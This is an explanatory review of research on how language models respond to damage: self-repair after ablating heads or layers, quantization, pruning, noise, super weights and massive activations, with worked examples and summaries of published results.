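A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the model computes the logits from that stream, so researchers can calculate a component's direct effect, which is how much its output contributes to the logit of the correct token. The total effect of removing the component is the change in that logit when the outputs of all later components can change as well.

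Suppose, in an invented example, that a head adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit. When a researcher removes it, later components add back 1.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6. Judged by ablation alone, the head seems less than a third as important as its direct effect suggests. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the difference as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

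which here is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4.

At least two mechanisms can produce these numbers. A backup component might contribute 1.4 only when the head is deleted. Or a later component might normally subtract 1.4 in response to the head's output, and stop doing so when the head is deleted.

| Mechanism | Condition | Head | Later component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Intact | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
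| Backup | Head removed | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Opposition | Intact | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Opposition | Head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the logit falls by 0.6 and the formula gives a self-repair of 1.4. But only the backup preserves any support for the correct answer. With opposition, nothing replaces the head's contribution, and 0.6 accurately measures what that contribution was after the subtraction.

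### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both mechanisms in a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They tested it on 1,209 prompts that require factual recall, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model considered most likely. For resample ablation, they used replacement activations from 15 other prompts, because single replacements gave noisy results.

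McGrath and colleagues expected removing a layer to do at least as much damage as losing its direct effect on the model's output, since later layers might also depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than that. In one example, removing the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

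Late MLP layers also contributed to the compensation. In the intact model, they reduced the logit of the most likely token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. They reduced it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was missing. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Attention layers provided a much larger share of the compensation after early deletions than after later ones. Compensation followed the size of the deleted contribution most closely at layer 23, where that size explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation for deletions there came from MLP layers erasing less, rather than from a backup taking over.

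Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair. Wang and colleagues had found backup heads in GPT-2 Small in 2022, and OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without any dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. It might still increase self-repair, since they did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout.

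It is puzzling that a model trained without dropout would become robust to deletion, since nothing is deliberately deleted during its training. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break components by accident, and that this "natural dropout" would favor robustness. They also mention superposition as a possible cause, but they tested neither idea.

### Single heads on ordinary text

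Removing a whole attention layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed individual heads, mainly by resample ablation, and tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. They also tested other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect, because most heads contribute to the output on only a few tokens.

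Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it rarely restored the head's whole effect. The amount of self-repair also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens there was hardly any, and on others the model restored more than it had lost, so deleting the head improved its prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect on a token hardly predicted how much deleting the head would hurt the model's prediction.

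Part of the compensation came from normalization, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the model computes the logits. Heads often write in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing one makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards, the logit changes by

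(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

as long as no other component reacts. For example, take a head that adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, and suppose that removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the head's effect has apparently returned, although no other component has done anything differently.

This kind of repair does little for the prediction. Suppose another token has a logit of 14, which the head does not affect. Removing the head cuts the correct token's lead over it from 1 to 0.5. Normalization then enlarges both logits by 2%, which adds 0.29 to the correct token's logit but only 0.01 to its lead.

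Ablating one head of Pythia-160M shrank the normalization divisor on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, and treat the result as a rough indication. Elsewhere their paper gives 30% as normalization's share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

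They also traced erasure to individual neurons. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet on more than 40% of the selected tokens, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their changes largely cancelled out, so a few strong neurons are only part of the explanation.

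### Backup heads that single ablations miss

GPT-2 Small can complete sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". A few "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Wang and colleagues found that when these heads are removed, other "backup" heads copy the name instead.

A researcher who removed one head at a time would probably miss the backups, because removing a backup does little while the name movers are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways of finding the eight known backups. It scored each by the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.603. A method that compares the intact model with one that has already lost its three name movers scored 0.941, but it works only if the researcher already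 knows which heads to remove.

Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, not only after other heads are deleted. When researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they copied the name there too. This fits the iterative inference hypothesis, according to which the residual stream holds a provisional prediction that each layer refines. On this account, a later head copies the name only if an earlier head hasn't already done so, and self-repair would need no special mechanism for dealing with damage.

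The hypothesis does not cover every head. Neither induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, nor heads that look up the previous token seem to have this protection. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be too basic, or too complicated, for several heads to attempt in turn.

Overlap between heads can also disappear during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines two heads in the very small Pythia-14M that attend to words that disambiguate other words. At training step 2,000, removing both heads did much more damage than removing either alone. This suggests that each could partly compensate for the loss of the other, although removing two heads that did separate, useful work would also do more damage than removing one. By the end of training, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

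### Opposition before the damage

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is mostly opposition that was already present. They tested how four open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, swapping the values of one or two "core" neurons between a true statement and its false counterpart removed 53% to 57% of the difference between the model's verdicts.

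They then varied the dose on the core neurons and measured what later components contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should do nothing at first and then rise. A component that always opposes the core should change in proportion to the dose, following

contribution = a + γλ

where a is a constant and γ is negative for opposition. Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

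A component with a negative slope can still be a backup, since the slope is also negative if a component contributes nothing in the intact model and steadily more as the core's signal weakens. A component's effect before any intervention is better evidence of opposition. In each model, the component that Ahmad and colleagues single out already pushed against the correct verdict in the intact model, with contributions from −0.10 in Llama to −5.7 in Qwen. Other components on their list had little effect until the dose changed. For those components, "backup" and "opposition" may be two descriptions of the same response.

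The researchers selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about the model as a whole. They studied only one task and one answer token. In a second test, on GPT-2 Small's name-copying task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same kind of line, all with negative slopes.

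Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to normalization, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues mostly replaced a neuron's value with its value on a matching statement, which may not shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

Opposition also makes neurons harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues note that neurons that perform erasure may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because they respond to what the model has already computed. In the four models Ahmad and colleagues studied, the words linked to a neuron were easy to read but did not show whether the neuron supported the verdict. For example, one Llama neuron strongly suppresses "lie" and "lying", but it works against the correct verdict on both true and false statements.

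### Skipping and swapping layers

Models can also tolerate the loss of an entire layer, though their accuracy sometimes drops considerably. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without further training, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy.

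Changing the first layer severely damaged performance. Lad and colleagues think this layer acts more like an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, so later layers cannot use the stream properly without it. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Belrose, Furman and colleagues likewise found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that deleting any layer except the first barely affected how well a model predicted text.

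Deeper models tolerated these changes better, but deleting a layer also removes a smaller share of a deeper model. One layer is about 8% of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and about 2% of GPT-2 XL's 48. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, possibly because it was trained with dropout or because its layers have fewer parameters.

Lad and colleagues attribute much of the robustness to residual connections, which carry each layer's input past it unchanged. If a layer is deleted, the next one receives nearly the same vector as usual, with one of its many terms missing. Without residual connections, the next layer would receive a vector from an earlier stage of processing that it never learned to use. Belrose and colleagues cite a 2016 study of image networks that supports this explanation. Networks with residual connections tolerated the loss of a layer even when no layers had been skipped during training,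 while convolutional networks without them did not.

Residual connections limit the damage from deleting a layer whether or not the model stores anything twice, so good performance after a deletion is weak evidence of redundancy. Good performance after swapping layers is even weaker evidence, because swapping removes no weights. Two layers that add unrelated facts to the residual stream could work in either order, yet deleting one of them would lose the facts it adds.

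Newer models may be less tolerant of swaps. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's contributions in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was also absent from Microsoft's Phi models and from GPT-2, one of the two families in which Lad and colleagues tested swaps.

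Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of a layer's contribution to test whether the next layer responds to it. Doubling the contribution strengthened the next layer's opposition to it, and the relationship was roughly linear. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output pointed partly in the same direction as the missing vector, most strongly in early layers. Ordinary correction could produce this apparent self-repair, because a layer that routinely subtracts part of what it receives will subtract less when it receives less. The researchers warn that a separate repair mechanism could also be involved.

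The models learn this correction. In OLMo 7B it was not visible after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next uses more context to remove the wrong ones, but they did not test this. The correction cannot be the only source of self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks it but still has backup heads.

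### A French neuron in a small and a large model

Deleting single neurons avoids some of the complications of deleting layers. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that detect French. Deleting one of them raised the loss on French text by 8% in a small Pythia model but by only 0.2% in a large one. Text in other languages was almost unaffected, which suggests that the deletion removed something specific to French.

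The smaller model has about 12,000 neurons and the larger one about 524,000, around 44 times as many. Deleting one neuron had an effect 40 times smaller in the larger model. This is roughly what one would expect if a fixed proportion of each model's neurons shared the processing of French. But the comparison covers only one neuron in each of two models, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

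A model can also divide a feature among several neurons without duplicating it. Gurnee and colleagues describe how a larger model can split a general feature into more specific ones, for example replacing one neuron for text in capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. If the larger model had similarly divided French among several neurons, deleting one would do little harm, but the model would still lose what that neuron represented.

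Researchers could test whether French neurons share work or act as backup copies by deleting several at once and checking whether the damage exceeds the sum of the losses from deleting each one alone. They would first have to find all the French neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that their method, which looks for the smallest set of neurons that can detect a feature, may miss important neurons that duplicate those already chosen.

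### Tolerance to deletion as a warning signal

In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) propose using redundancy to detect questions outside a specialised model's field. They assume that the model stores familiar subjects more redundantly than unfamiliar ones. If so, its answers to familiar questions should survive the loss of more neurons, and an answer that changes after the loss of only a few would suggest that the question is outside the field.

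One study tested two medical models built on Llama 2, EYE-LLaMA for eye medicine and MentaLLaMA for mental health. For each question, it listed the 30 most active neurons in a layer and switched them off five at a time until GPT-4o judged that the answer's meaning had changed. The fraction of the layer's neurons removed by then is the model's "dropout tolerance" for that question. The study compared this with the tolerance for known in-domain questions and averaged the results for layers 7, 15 and 22.

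The complete method distinguished familiar from unfamiliar questions well. On two sets of unfamiliar questions, its AUROC was 0.83 and 0.91 for EYE-LLaMA, and 0.95 and 0.96 for MentaLLaMA. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a random unfamiliar question as more unusual than a random familiar one. The tolerance of a single layer gave an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.58 for EYE-LLaMA, close to guessing, and 0.69 to 0.73 for MentaLLaMA.

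Converting that tolerance into a p-value raised the AUROC for layer 7 of EYE-LLaMA from 0.53 to 0.77 on questions about COVID-19. The p-value is the share of known questions with an equally extreme score. The increase is odd because AUROC depends only on the order of the questions, which the conversion preserves apart from ties. The treatment of questions whose answers never changed might explain some of the gain. The high AUROCs are therefore not straightforward evidence that familiar answers tolerate more damage.

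Multiple-choice questions made up 41% of the questions whose answers changed after the fewest deletions and 10% of those that needed the most. One of the two unfamiliar test sets contained only multiple-choice questions, so the method may partly detect a question's format rather than its subject.

Switching off at most 30 neurons in layer 7 of EYE-LLaMA, less than 1% of the layer, changed about 91% of its answers even to questions from its own field. The figure was 74% for layer 15 and 56% for layer 22. The experiment targeted the most active neurons, so it does not show how random deletions would affect the model. Gupta and colleagues also did not measure how the models store knowledge of their subjects, so the experiment cannot show that redundancy caused the differences in tolerance.

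### From compensation to storage

In self-repair, a component has a large direct effect but a much smaller total effect, which requires something later in the model to change when the component is deleted. Spreading a concept over many neurons does not by itself explain this. If each of 100 neurons carries a small part of a concept, deleting one does little harm because its direct effect was already small, as in the earlier deletion arithmetic.

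That change need not involve a second copy of the concept. Normalization enlarges whatever remains in the residual stream, and reduced opposition only means that other heads subtract less from the answer. Even real backup heads may depend on the same stored information as the main heads. When GPT-2 Small loses its name mover heads, other heads can still fetch "Mary" from its earlier position in the sentence, but corrupting the information at that position could make the main heads and the backups fail together.

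Redundancy can also exist without self-repair. If two heads carry the same information and each always adds 1.0 to the correct logit, removing one lowers the logit by 1.0. The other head's contribution stays the same, so the measured self-repair is zero, even though that head still carries the same information.

A test for redundant storage would have to track the concept itself as well as the answer's logit. Researchers could erase the concept from one set of neurons, check that another set still carries it, and then show that the model uses the remaining information. McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether a model that loses a feature restores the feature itself or only its effect on the output.

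## Noise, rounding and damaged weights in language models

Deleting a head or a layer removes one part of a model, whereas rounding, pruning and random noise change individual weights or activations, often billions at once. Language models tolerate a surprising amount of this damage, but many stop producing sensible text if they lose one particular weight or a few particular activations.

### Rounding as noise

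Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The simplest method takes the range between the smallest and largest weight in a group, divides it into equal steps, and rounds each weight to the nearest level. N bits give 2ᴺ levels, so the step is

Δ = (largest − smallest) / (2ᴺ − 1)

Rounding each weight to the nearest of a set of levels spaced Δ apart gives it an error between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with a standard deviation of about Δ/√12. For example, suppose the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 and range from −0.08 to 0.08.

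| Bits per weight | Levels | Step | Typical error relative to a typical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0006 | 1% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.011 | 15% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.023 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.053 | 80% |

Models can work despite errors of this size partly because a neuron adds up thousands of inputs. Independent errors mostly cancel in the sum, while the parts of a real signal reinforce one another.

Each bit removed from the weights roughly doubles the rounding noise, and the measured losses in performance follow a similar pattern. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports almost no loss at 4 bits with the best current methods, but a sharp drop in performance below that. Its method for 2-bit weights, which includes a recovery stage after rounding, kept 90% of the original accuracy on question answering.

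Rounding the activations as well adds more noise. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) found that rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits was largely harmless. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, plain rounding left openPangu-Embedded-7B with 95.4% of its original accuracy, and a better rounding algorithm raised this to 98.6%. On reasoning tasks, the accuracy loss stayed above 3% even with the better algorithms.

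The damage from rounding depends on the method as well as the number of bits. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% under an 8-bit scheme. A related model fell from 94.8% to 11.2% under the same 8-bit scheme. A good 4-bit method can therefore do less harm than a poorly matched 8-bit one.

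### Removing the smallest weights

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero wherever they are in the model. Researchers usually measure the damage using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

*AutoAssumption* (2026) compares pruning methods on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model with a perplexity of 5.68 on Wikipedia text. One method removes the smallest weights. Another, Wanda, chooses weights based on both their size and how large their inputs usually are.

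| Weights removed | Perplexity, smallest weights first | Perplexity, Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.81 | 5.70 |
| 20% | 6.02 | 5.82 |
| 30% | 6.67 | 6.00 |
| 40% | 8.59 | 6.39 |

Removing half the weights reduced average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.4% to 48.2% with the first method and to 55.2% with Wanda. Both methods fail when more weights are removed. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) found that LLaMA-2-13B degrades rapidly once simple rules remove more than 60% of its weights. *UniPruning* (2025) reports perplexities several orders of magnitude higher than normal when 70% of the weights are removed.

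If a layer's weights follow a bell curve, the smallest 40% contain only 3.5% of the total squared weight. Removing them disturbs the layer's output by roughly √0.035, or 19%, slightly more than the 15% from 4-bit rounding in the example above. Removing a random 40% would disturb it by about 63%. These results therefore show that many weights contribute little, but they don't show that a model can lose any 40% of its weights.

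A model can lose far more of its weights if the remaining ones can adapt. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) removed 90% of the weights of OPT-125M, a small model with an original perplexity of 27.6. Wanda, which does not retrain the model, gave a perplexity of 4,333, while a method that prunes in stages and adjusts the model as it goes gave 79.8. The surviving weights could relearn much of what the model had lost, which is different from the model having stored that information redundantly before pruning.

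### Random noise and flipped bits

Spreading a concept across many neurons helps when noise is proportional to each weight, but not when every neuron gets independent noise of equal size. Suppose every weight has a random error of 20% of its value. If a concept depends on one weight of 1, its reading is off by about 20%. If it depends on 100 neurons with values of 0.1 and weights of 0.1, the errors mostly cancel and the reading is typically off by only 2%. Rounding weights to equally spaced values is closer to the equal-noise case, because small weights get errors as large as those of big ones.

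*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses this kind of proportional noise to model brain damage because researchers can increase its strength gradually. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) uses it to simulate analog computer chips, whose stored weights are never exact. It reports that diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, lose less performance than ordinary models under the same noise. The two kinds of model have different training objectives, so this comparison is weak evidence of how either distributes its concepts.

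Noise can also affect activations. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbed the activations for one sentence and asked the model whether anything had happened. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. Most models answered "yes" at least 95.9% of the time under the strongest Gaussian noise, and at least 66% of the time under the strongest dropout. The noise may have pushed the models towards "yes" without their detecting it, but either way it affected the output, so later layers had not fully removed it.

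Hardware faults can change a weight much more drastically. In a common 16-bit format, one bit stores the sign of a number, eight store its exponent and seven store its leading digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes a weight of 0.02 by less than 1%, but flipping the first exponent bit turns it into about 7 × 10³⁶. *ReaLM* (2025) simulates hardware timing errors by injecting errors into the higher bits, because timing errors often affect those bits. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes how infinite or undefined values can spread through attention and MLP layers and make the output incoherent. Distributing a concept does not protect it from such faults, because one enormous number dominates every sum that includes it.

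### Stable regions

Small shifts in a model's activations often have very little effect until they pass a threshold. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the vectors A and B that a model computes for the last tokens of two prompts after its first layer. While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

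and increased α from 0 to 1 in small steps. They then measured how far the model's final vector moved.

Two prompts about a house at the end of a street differed only in their last words, "was very" and "was in". As the activations moved from the first prompt's to the second's, the output barely changed at first, then jumped near the middle and flattened out again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as clouds of "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which the output changes little, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

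The experiments used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. Results were similar in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not in Gemma. The regions are large, since moving between two prompts usually crossed one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of neurons switched sign along the way.

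The plateau could result from error correction, with later layers removing small deviations. Heimersheim and Mendel found similar plateaus in GPT-2, and their work drew on a theory of how networks can compute with features in superposition. A threshold that cancels weak interference would produce such a plateau.

Janiak and colleagues divide each change in the output by the total change between the two prompts. A flat curve can therefore mean that the model suppressed a small shift, which would be error correction, or that it greatly amplified the difference once the vector crossed the boundary, which would not. Their experiment also left the vectors of all earlier tokens unchanged, so later layers could still read the original context from them.

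They also did not add random noise, which is less likely to reach a boundary. In Qwen2-0.5B, whose residual stream has 896 dimensions, a random shift as long as the distance from A to B typically moves the vector only about 3% (1/√896) of the way towards B. A model can therefore seem robust to random shifts just because so many directions do not matter. To distinguish this from error correction, researchers would have to follow a disturbed vector through the layers and check whether it returns towards the original.

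### One weight in Llama-7B

The tolerance described so far applies to typical weights and directions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found exceptions that matter more than thousands of other large weights combined. They call these super weights, and Llama-7B has one.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
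|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Remove 7,000 of the largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Remove it but restore the activation it produces | 50.1% | 721 |

Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Removing the weight generally made common words and punctuation more likely and meaningful words less likely.

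Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have at most three super weights, and the maximum was six. All of them are in the down projection of an MLP layer (its second matrix), usually early in the model. A super weight connects one neuron to one dimension of the residual stream. It multiplies an already large activation, which produces an enormous value in that dimension. Residual connections then carry this value through most of the model.

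Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already described such large activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while a typical activation is about 0.2. At most four occur, in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Yu and colleagues' super weight for this model also writes to dimension 2533, so the two studies seem to have found parts of the same mechanism.

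A single input dimension to one MLP layer may determine whether massive activations appear, according to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In many recent models, each MLP neuron's value is the product of two weighted sums of the input, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. When one input is very large, both sums can grow in proportion to it, so doubling that input can roughly quadruple the layer's output.

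### Constants that control attention

Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero. Accuracy fell from 69.0% to 36.8%, and perplexity became too large to compute. Setting the same number of typical activations to zero did no harm. When they instead replaced the massive activations with their average values, accuracy was 68.9% and perplexity did not change.

The model works just as well when these activations are the same for every input, so they carry almost no information about the text. Later layers rely on them as constants. This is the clearest case of the difference between zero and mean ablation described in the previous section.

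The constants mainly affect attention. An attention head gives every earlier token a score, then converts the scores into weights that are proportional to their exponentials and add up to 1. For example, if 100 ordinary tokens each have a score of −5 and the first token has a score of 1, the first token receives about 80% of the attention. If its massive activation disappears and its score also drops to −5, it receives only 1%. The other 99% goes to the ordinary tokens, and the head adds a mixture of their contents to the residual stream.

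Sun and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations attract much of the attention in this way and contribute nearly the same vector each time. When they trained a version of GPT-2 with a separate learned constant in each attention head, it performed equally well and developed no massive activations. Models therefore do not need this weak point. However, Sun and colleagues did not report what happens when the new constants are deleted, so these could be just as critical.

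Attention control also does not fully explain a super weight's effects. Restoring the massive activation in Llama-7B recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but perplexity remained over a hundred times its normal value. The super weight affects the same dimension for every token, so some of the remaining damage may come from tokens without massive activations.

A super weight may be necessary for a model to work without storing what the model learns. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports failed attempts to train only the 100 to 8,192 most important weights while keeping the rest fixed. This failure is easier to understand if super weights set a scale that other computations depend on.

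### Critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for small sets of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. They added strong noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero until perplexity rose at least tenfold, which took between 3 and 45 neurons.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
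|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B and by about three in Qwen2.5-72B, although the abstract attributes the larger figure to a 72-billion-parameter model. Qwen2.5-72B's score still fell to zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills. Removing up to 1,000 random neurons from each of three large models raised perplexity only gradually.

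Most critical neurons were in the outer layers, particularly in the down projection. They therefore seem to be values that MLP layers write to the residual stream, not neurons in the narrower sense used so far. They may well be massive activations, because ranking by absolute change favours neurons with large values, and setting a massive activation to zero is known to cause collapse.

Qin and colleagues reject this explanation because the results were the same at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision. But that only rules out a rounding artefact, since an activation of 2,600 is just as large at 64 bits. Replacing the critical values with their averages, as Sun and colleagues did, would be a more informative test.

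In Llama-3.2-1B, removing any one of the four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. This pattern suggests that the neurons are redundant, with any one of them able to preserve most of the function. Qin and colleagues infer instead that the neurons form a circuit in which each depends on the others, but in that case losing one should disable the rest. Llama-7B seems to lack this redundancy, because removing a single weight is enough to break it.

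Other kinds of model have similar weak points. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found that zeroing a few neurons severely corrupts the output of models that process both images and text, while zeroing the same number of random neurons has little effect. Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Qwen3-30B-A3B produces repetitive and uninformative text after losing 3 of its 6,144 experts.

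These findings do not show that a concept is stored in one place. Removing a model's massive activations makes it fail at every subject, whereas removing a concept should cause failures mainly where that concept matters. A model could have thoroughly distributed concepts and still depend on a few numbers to process any of them.

### Outliers and rotation

A massive activation is a problem for quantization because it stretches the range that the levels must cover. Suppose a token's ordinary activations lie between −1 and 1 and are stored in 8 bits. The step between levels is 2/255, or about 0.008. Adding one activation of 2,600 increases the step to about 10, so all the ordinary values round to the same level.

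Quantizers can limit the damage by giving each token its own range, since only a few tokens have massive activations. Yu and colleagues went further by replacing the largest activation with a typical one, rounding, and then restoring the original. Ordinary 8-bit rounding of weights and activations raised the perplexity of OLMo-7B from 7.51 to 8.70, while their method raised it only to 7.80.

Weights have the same problem. Rounding a super weight carelessly can damage the whole model, but extending the rounding range to include it makes the other weights less accurate. Yu and colleagues found that AWQ, a popular quantization method, multiplies Llama-7B's super weight by 12 before rounding, which protects it without anyone having to identify it. *D²Quant* (2026) describes down-projection matrices as a well-known bottleneck below 4 bits and gives them special treatment.

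Some of the best quantization methods, including QuaRot and SpinQuant, rotate the activations and adjust the weights to match, so the model computes the same function. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a rotation can spread an activation of 2,600 evenly across all of them, contributing about 41 or −41 to each. The range shrinks from about 2,600 to about 80, and the gap between adjacent rounding levels shrinks in proportion.

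Here a more distributed code does make a model more robust to rounding, because the rounding error depends on the largest value in each group. The rotation makes individual dimensions harder to interpret, but like the 45° rotation in the first section, it is reversible and adds neither superposition nor redundancy.

### Spare capacity or a learned code

Language models may withstand noise simply because they have unused parameters. *Linger and Lose* (2026) tested how much rounding models with only 25 million parameters could tolerate, using a score for how much factual knowledge they had stored. With simple rounding after training, the score was 1.71 at 8 bits, close to its original value, but 0.14 at 4 bits and zero at 3 bits. More advanced rounding methods did little better.

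Training the models with rounding in place gave a score of 1.00 at 4 bits and 0.55 at 3 bits. A model can therefore learn to store facts in a form that withstands rounding, though it stores fewer of them. The same trade-off between capacity and protection appears in the mathematics of error correction.

These small models lost most of their facts at a precision that barely harms the benchmark scores of models hundreds of times larger. The small models may have had less spare capacity, but the tests also differ. *Linger and Lose* cites work in which 3-bit models did reasonably well on ordinary language benchmarks. Scores on such benchmarks could stay high even if a model lost rarely used facts.

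Larger models might learn codes that resist noise better. Conklin and Smith (2024) argue this in *Representations as Language*, based on experiments with very small transformers, with 64, 128 or 256 dimensions, that translate sentences into formal expressions. They divided the range of each dimension into equal bins and calculated the entropy of the distribution of activations across the bins. The more evenly the activations are spread, the higher the entropy.

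Entropy fell slowly late in training, and fell further in the larger models. Conklin and Smith compare this to Morse code, which builds long messages from only two signals. On a noisy line, an operator can tell a dot from a dash more easily than one of 26 letters from another. Similarly, a model with more dimensions could use fewer distinct values in each and so tolerate more noise.

They inferred robustness because the models kept their accuracy late in training, when weight updates behave much like random noise. They did not test it by adding noise to the representations or the weights. The compression was also slight, at least in the middle-sized model, whose entropy was still about 95% of the maximum at the end of training.

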